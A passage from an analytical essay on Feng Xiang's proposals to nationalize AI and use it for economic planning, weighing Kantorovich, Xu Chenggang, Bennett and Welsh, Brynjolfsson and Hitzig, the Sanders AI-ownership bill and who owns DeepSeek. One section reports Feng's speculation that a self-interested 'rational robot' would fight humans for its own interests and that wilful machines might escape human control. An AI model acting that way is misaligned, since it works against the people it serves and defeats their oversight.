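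Data from government bodies and public services comes closest to what Feng has in mind. In *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见* (2024) ("Opinions on Speeding Up the Development and Use of Public Data"), the Party and government call it a basic national strategic resource. Even for this data, they want development to be "market-driven" under government guidance, with authorized operators using it.

The government has since moved on to registering data rights. Wang Yunshan (2026) reports in *《2026年数字经济发展工作要点》印发* ("Work Plan for the Digital Economy in 2026 Issued") that the National Data Administration wants to speed up work on a single national registration system. Under its trial guidelines for data property registration, the right to operate data lets a company sell it, license it, invest it in another business or pledge it as security. The April draft created no new right that a company could enforce against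 others, though a certificate might help it get a loan, according to *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* on the law firm blog China IP Law Update (2026). Zhejiang province registers data as a form of intellectual property and had issued more than 31,000 certificates by April 2026, according to China IPR (2026).

The state closely supervises this market. In *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, estimates that official exchanges handled or registered about 20 percent of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021. In June 2026 the government stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because local governments were using them to get around debt limits. The commission warns that collecting and standardizing data for sale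 also makes it easier for the state to use. The commission's job is to look for security threats from China, but the 2022 policy supports its warning, since it gives agencies access to company data for their official duties without nationalizing the data.

### Nuclear weapons and rational robots

The ban on private ownership of core AI platforms also covers any "exclusive cutting-edge technology". In the 2018 essay, Feng justifies the ban by comparing AI to nuclear and biochemical weapons. He argues that as long as such things exist, only a strong and stable state can keep society safe.

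The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for trained AI models because a model is a file that can be copied. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and takes large, visible plants to make. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and if China nationalized the company, every downloaded copy would still work. The comparison suits advanced chips better because they are physical objects that a government can count and stop at a border. Even this control has limits, as a Chinese lab came within about three months of the best closed models although the United States has restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022.

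States also keep nuclear weapons under guard and hope never to use them. Feng wants AI used throughout the economy, because this is supposed to create wealth for everyone. It is hard to see how a state could guard AI as closely as a warhead while using it in every factory and hospital.

Open-weight models weaken Feng's argument about rent and add to his worry about safety. Because anyone can download these models, nobody has exclusive possession of them, so nobody can charge much for them or control what people do with them. According to Krywko, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a "dystopian hellscape". Feng would probably share some of Ball's alarm, since the communism Feng advocates puts the state in charge of the technology.

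Feng's second safety argument is about the values machines learn. At the Shanghai lecture, a student asked about Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Feng replied that machines have obeyed people so far, but people have conflicting interests and will train different values into them. He argued that the first principle of capitalist society is self-interest, and that a machine that learned it would fight for its own interests against ours. He calls such a machine a "rational robot", after the rational, self-interested person of economics textbooks.

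This is a reason to care about who trains AI, but it doesn't show that a state would do better than a company. States have their own interests, and Feng himself worries about military AI. He also told another questioner that machines with a will of their own would follow a path humans cannot control, perhaps keeping us as pets. If he is right, public ownership would not save us once machines had such a will.

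### The risk of a state monopoly

A state that owned all the leading AI would have more power than any of the companies Feng fears, because it also has the police and the courts. Feng says little about this. In the lecture he calls governments leading competitors in the race to collect data, and says China does it best, with a camera every 50 meters along the roads of its big cities. He grants that this may be unsettling for privacy, but credits the cameras with a large fall in violent crime and says they make difficult cases easier to solve. He may be right, but he criticizes Facebook for offering the same trade of privacy for convenience. Facebook's users can at least opt out by closing their accounts, which someone walking down a street in Beijing can't do.

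Feng knows that the state's power needs checks, and his 2018 book calls for constitutional reform, according to Mishra. But the essay's argument depends on that reform having already happened, because it relies on a "strong and stable" state and Feng doesn't say who would restrain it.

Recent American proposals would share ownership of AI rather than transfer all of it to the state. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, payable in stock. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit everyone. His argument differs from Feng's and would hold even if AI were safe and nobody lost a job.

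The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm it. The commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that harm the public. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual dividend of 5 percent could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The dividend would total $350 billion a year. If the money came from company dividends, private shareholders would be due the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Even then, $1,000 a year is far below the living income that Feng wants for people without work.

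A milder plan would have OpenAI donate shares to a public fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). This would give the public some of the income but do less to limit the company's power.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that Sanders's bill would give the government major control over AI companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. This worry is fair because the government also has to regulate these companies, and a strict safety rule could reduce the value of its own shares. The worry applies even more to Feng's plan, under which the state would own the leading AI outright.

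Feng expected mass unemployment and the demand for welfare to drive nationalization. In the United States, support for public ownership has come before mass unemployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Technology layoffs were rising at the time, but most Americans still had jobs.

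## Economic planning by AI and Feng's view of Chinese socialism

A state that owned the leading AI would still have to decide what the economy should make. In a market, prices determine much of this. When steel runs short, its price rises, and firms that can manage with less buy less, even if they never learn what caused the shortage. Feng argued in 2018 that AI could do this job by processing huge amounts of information through "intensive feedback loops". The essay gives no example, but such a loop would presumably record what people make and use, detect a shortage, change the production targets, and check whether the change had worked.

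In the Shanghai lecture a year later, Feng said that planning is not obsolete and had only been unsuited to an age of undeveloped technology, and that people might one day plan well enough to consider everyone's needs. For support, he paraphrased Lenin, without naming a text, and mentioned a Soviet mathematician who proposed a comprehensive model of planning in the 1960s and won the Nobel Prize in economics.

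### Kantorovich and the Soviet planners

The mathematician must be Leonid Kantorovich, the only Soviet citizen to win that prize, but Feng's date is more than twenty years too late. According to *In the service of plenty*, a history of Kantorovich's career, engineers from a plywood trust brought him a problem in 1938 about cutting machines that worked at different speeds on different materials. He published a general solution in January 1939, in a booklet with a print run of a thousand. The method, which economists now call linear programming, finds the largest possible total, such as the value of output, from limited resources. By 1942 Kantorovich had written a version for the whole economy, but his book on the subject came out only in 1959. He won the Lenin Prize in 1965 and shared the Nobel Prize in 1975 with Tjalling Koopmans, who had developed similar methods in the United States.

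Feng also said that the model explained why planned economies might succeed or fail, but it only calculates the best plan from given figures. Its reception is a better test of Feng's claim that planning failed because technology was too weak. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, turned Kantorovich down in the 1940s and again in 1954. One of its reasons in 1954 was that the method needed too much information and computing power, which supports Feng. But its economists also objected that Kantorovich's valuations clashed with Marx's theory that labor alone creates value, and faster computers would not have resolved that objection. Kantorovich recalled that at a meeting in the 1940s a statistician warned him that "the fascist Pareto" (the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto) also talked about an optimum.

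Kantorovich's own aims grew more modest. A colleague recalled that he thought hopes of optimizing the entire Soviet economy were exaggerated, and in the 1970s he worked mostly on smaller problems such as transport.

### A plan for two goods

Suppose an economy makes two goods, x and y. Each unit of x takes two machine-hours, each unit of y takes one, and a unit of either takes a tonne of steel. There are 100 machine-hours and 80 tonnes of steel. The planners value a unit of x at 3 and a unit of y at 2, so they want to make 3x + 2y as large as possible while keeping 2x + y within 100 and x + y within 80.

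| Plan | Machine-hours used | Steel used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of x, none of y | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| None of x, 80 of y | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 20 of x, 60 of y | 100 | 80 | 180 |

The third plan is the best, and it uses up both resources. With one more machine-hour, the economy could make 21 of x and 59 of y. With one more tonne of steel, it could make 19 of x and 62 of y. Either combination is worth 181, so an extra hour or tonne adds 1 to the value of output. Economists call this increase the resource's shadow price.

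Planners can use shadow prices to delegate decisions. Suppose a factory manager wants to make a third good that takes one machine-hour and two tonnes of steel. At the shadow prices, those resources cost 3, so the good is worth making only if its value exceeds 3. The manager can work this out without seeing the whole plan. Bentzel's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 prize explains that Kantorovich concluded a socialist economy could decentralize production in this way without losing efficiency. Feng wants an alternative to price signals, but Kantorovich, on whose work he relies, recommended calculating prices and using them.

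The computer can solve the problem only after someone has supplied the figures. If people now value y at 1 instead of 2, the best plan is to make 50 of x and no y, worth 150, while the old plan is worth only 120. Or suppose the manager of the steelworks reports a capacity of 70 tonnes to get an easier target. Given that figure, the computer correctly recommends 30 of x and 40 of y, worth 170, which is 10 less than the economy could have produced. More computing power would not help in either case.

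### Xu Chenggang on where the figures come from

The economist Xu Chenggang (2018) argued in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("AI, the Industrial Revolution and Institutions") that AI cannot supply these figures without a market. Xu was responding to a wider debate in China about reviving the planned economy with big data, and did not mention Feng.

Xu first argues that data about what people want come from their choices in markets. Alibaba knows a lot about shoppers because they shop there. If the market were abolished, the old data would soon go out of date, because new products keep appearing and people don't know whether they want something until they have seen it. Xu accepts that planning could work if technology stopped changing and factories only made what they had made before.

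This argument is weaker if the planner still lets people choose what to buy. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, recounts a 1930s proposal by the Polish economist Oskar Lange. A planning board would set prices and correct them by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. AI could make such corrections every hour. Purchases would still show what shoppers wanted, even though the state owned the factories. Feng's feedback loops may be something like this, which would explain why his essay at one point calls the result a "planned market economy".

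Xu's argument about innovation is harder to answer. Inventors usually lack money, and nobody can know in advance which inventions will succeed. Venture capitalists risk their funds on the ones they think will, and Xu thinks a state that replaced the market would destroy both groups' incentives. A planner can use sales figures to track demand for existing products such as umbrellas, but has no such figures for a product that nobody has made.

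Xu also distinguishes hard data, which instruments can measure and send, from soft data, which they can't, such as an investor's sense of whether a founder is trustworthy or a wine taster's judgment. Lastly, Xu borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. People reason from partial and sometimes contradictory knowledge, so they cannot write down one correct goal for a whole society, and a machine pursuing the goal they give it cannot do better than they do.

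Xu's expectation that AI would be useful only in narrow, familiar settings has aged badly, since today's general-purpose models handle a wide range of tasks that nobody trained them for separately. Xu's point about goals has held up better. Xu accepts that AI might run most of a company, because a company has a simple goal, profit. But a national economy has to serve people who want different things, and greater intelligence doesn't settle how much each of them should get.

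Xu also disputes Feng's explanation of why planning failed. Xu writes that one basic cause of the famine during China's Great Leap Forward was that information could not get through, because of the political system rather than the technology. The economist Acemoglu (2023) makes a related point about the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, which better computers might have made easier.

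### Bennett and Welsh on learning from mistakes

Bennett and Welsh replied directly to Feng in *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (Quillette, 2022). They argued that machine learning imitates its training data without understanding, and so breaks down when circumstances change. Their example is software for spotting feral trees from the air, which makes many more errors at a different time of day from the one in its training photographs. As a general objection to AI, their argument is now out of date for the same reason as Xu's.

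Bennett and Welsh's better argument would apply to an AI of any intelligence. An economy can exploit, by doing what has worked best so far, or explore, by trying something else in case it works better. An economy with one plan only exploits, while one with many independent producers also explores, since they try different things and copy whatever succeeds. Bennett and Welsh conclude that even the cleverest possible AI would do best to copy itself, divide up the work and let each copy adapt to local conditions. Customers would then correct mistakes by buying elsewhere.

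This supports spreading out decisions, but it doesn't show that private individuals must own the firms. A state could own many competing firms and let each run its own AI. It would have to let failing firms close, though, and officials may be reluctant to close a firm they have backed. Criticism also helps find mistakes, but Bennett and Welsh argue that a one-party state punishes it and can use AI to watch critics.

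Feng himself gave an example of this problem in the 2014 dialogue, complaining that Chinese universities judged their teachers by journal articles, grants and rankings because administrators needed good results to win promotion. The teachers responded by chasing journal publications and impact factors, and public money was wasted. They met the planners' targets at the expense of the teaching that the targets were supposed to improve. An AI that received only the publication figures would rate the universities as doing well.

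### The best case for planning

The best recent case that AI weakens these objections comes from two American economists, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025). *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that planners can never gather all the knowledge they need, because much of it is local and hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI turns a growing share of this knowledge into data and lets one decision-maker process far more of it. One of Hayek's examples was a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for steamships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. A retailer's headquarters may now have more of this kind of knowledge than the person on the spot.

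They put the trade-off into a model of a headquarters and N local managers. Central direction multiplies the value of each manager's effort by λ, because the headquarters can coordinate the sites. A manager working alone can obtain a share α of the uncoordinated value. If the headquarters can handle K sites, and local knowledge can be transferred to it, then central ownership is sure to do better when

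λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If α is 0.2 and headquarters can handle only five of ten cafes, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, a factor of about 1.25 is enough. But as long as managers can't pass their knowledge on to headquarters, local ownership is better in the model, because a manager who owns the cafe has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes.

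Some companies have already used technology to centralize decisions. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to take this much further, although they say people may keep an advantage in rare cases and in turbulent times.

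Walmart is still a poor model for a national plan. Its suppliers can sell to someone else and its shoppers can leave, so it gets prices and complaints from a market it does not control. A state that planned everything would have to do without these or recreate them. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, the Beijing-based economist Zou (2025) accepts that AI improves planning within companies and governments, but argues that such planning works best inside a competitive market. Zou adds that a comprehensive planner would struggle to get truthful reports, like the one the steelworks failed to give. The AI company Thinking Machines similarly blames the failure of central planning on the nature of productive knowledge rather than a lack of intelligence, in a passage quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek.

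Fernández Salguero has tested planning in a simulated economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss, which counts unmet needs, inequality and other harms, was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market. This is very weak evidence about real economies because the simulation's design, which Fernández Salguero explains openly, favors the planner. The planner knows which goods go into making which others, while the market's firms do not use this information. In a typical run, about 41 percent of sectors have no firm, and the planner's score for violating people's rights is fixed at zero.

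Planning can be defended on moral grounds even if it doesn't outperform the market. Market prices give more weight to people with more money, so the values of 3 and 2 in the small plan would partly reflect who could afford x and y. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that markets respond to wants, which advertising shapes, and that advanced AI might understand people's needs better. It describes a democratic socialism in which AI offers a wide range of policy options. This is more modest than Feng's plan and easier to defend, because people could compare the options and reject the ones they disliked.

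A planned economy could work without being communist. The Soviet Union, for example, combined planning with wage labor for decades. AI planning would remove one obstacle to communism, but people would still have to decide to distribute goods by need and produce enough to do so.

### Feng's changing account of Chinese socialism

Feng thinks China is well placed to take these steps, but his descriptions of the country vary a good deal. In 2012 he wrote that China "by and large has abandoned socialism" and taken up capitalism to modernize. He made the remark in an argument about piracy, but he repeats the idea later in the article, referring to China's "revived capitalist market".

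Feng is more careful in the 2014 dialogue. He warns against confusing Marxism as an official ideology, which has become dogma, with Marxism as a critique of bourgeois right, which he wants to keep. He also observes that "Marxism-Leninism" had almost become a sensitive term on the Chinese internet. Under private ownership, he says, capital dominates the market and inequality can only grow, so the state must intervene strongly through regulation, taxes, welfare and action against corruption. In his view, whether the gap narrows in China depends on repairing the bond between the Party and the people, since the Party exists to serve them.

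In Feng's account, that repair often happens after courts fail to settle a dispute. The Party steps in only once people strike or petition officials above the local level. This is also a feedback loop, and it works only if people can protest in these ways.

Four years later, the essay presents China's socialist market economy as a possible solution to the problems of AI. Feng mostly praises the system's aim, writing that it "aims to harness the fruits of production for the whole population" and "can lead the way". The essay's main claim about existing conditions is that the state monitors private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and that these companies do not regard themselves as beyond social control. Even if that is true, most of the profits could still go to shareholders.

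Read this way, the essay does not contradict the earlier texts, because a country can have a largely capitalist economy and a ruling party committed to something else. But the essay leaves out the condition that Feng set in 2014, so its readers would not learn from it that he thought the Party's bond with the people needed repair. China was also some way from meeting the aim. By Xu's figures, also from 2018, household income made up only a little over a third of the country's economic output, one of the lowest shares in the world.

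Another difficulty is that, in the 2019 lecture, Feng considers deep state involvement bad for a healthy socialist market economy but necessary for communism. The two views are compatible if the market economy is a temporary stage for China and harming it is an acceptable result of moving to communism. Feng does not say this, and in 2018 he expected the same market economy to lead the way.

Feng told the audience that AI would test accepted Marxist theories, in the spirit of Mao's *On Practice*. He did not say what result would count against them, but China's AI industry provides at least a partial test of what he wrote about China.

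### Who owns and directs China's AI companies

DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI companies, began as a private venture that Liang Wenfeng launched in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). State investors have since bought in. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that investors in the latest funding round hold 17.3 percent of the company through a single partnership. The largest contributors were the private company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, with about 9.6 percent of the round each. State-owned China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the round, which works out to a little over 1 percent of DeepSeek. The round valued the company at about $92 billion.

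The state matters more as a source of money across the whole industry. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, finds that state investors have put money into DeepSeek, its rival Zhipu and other leading technology firms. According to the data provider Zerone, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The money passes through national funds, local government vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged investors to make early, long-term investments in young "hard technology" companies.

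This complicates Xu's argument about innovation, because a state can evidently fund a great deal of venture capital. But it fits the argument in one respect, since a private hedge fund took the first risk on DeepSeek. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which suits an industry where companies compete for money that comes largely from the state.

Feng was therefore right that the Chinese state has strong control over private technology companies, and this control has tightened since 2018. But he also wanted to bar private companies from owning core AI platforms, which China has not done. State investors hold shares alongside private ones, and whatever China Mobile earns from DeepSeek reaches ordinary people only if the government chooses to spend it on them.

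China also has no plan that decides how much computing power each company gets. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's technology giants have doubled their AI spending to $139 billion. Yet Liang says that DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models". In a planned economy, an agency would decide whether DeepSeek got the machines it needed, but in China in 2026 Liang has to find the money for them.
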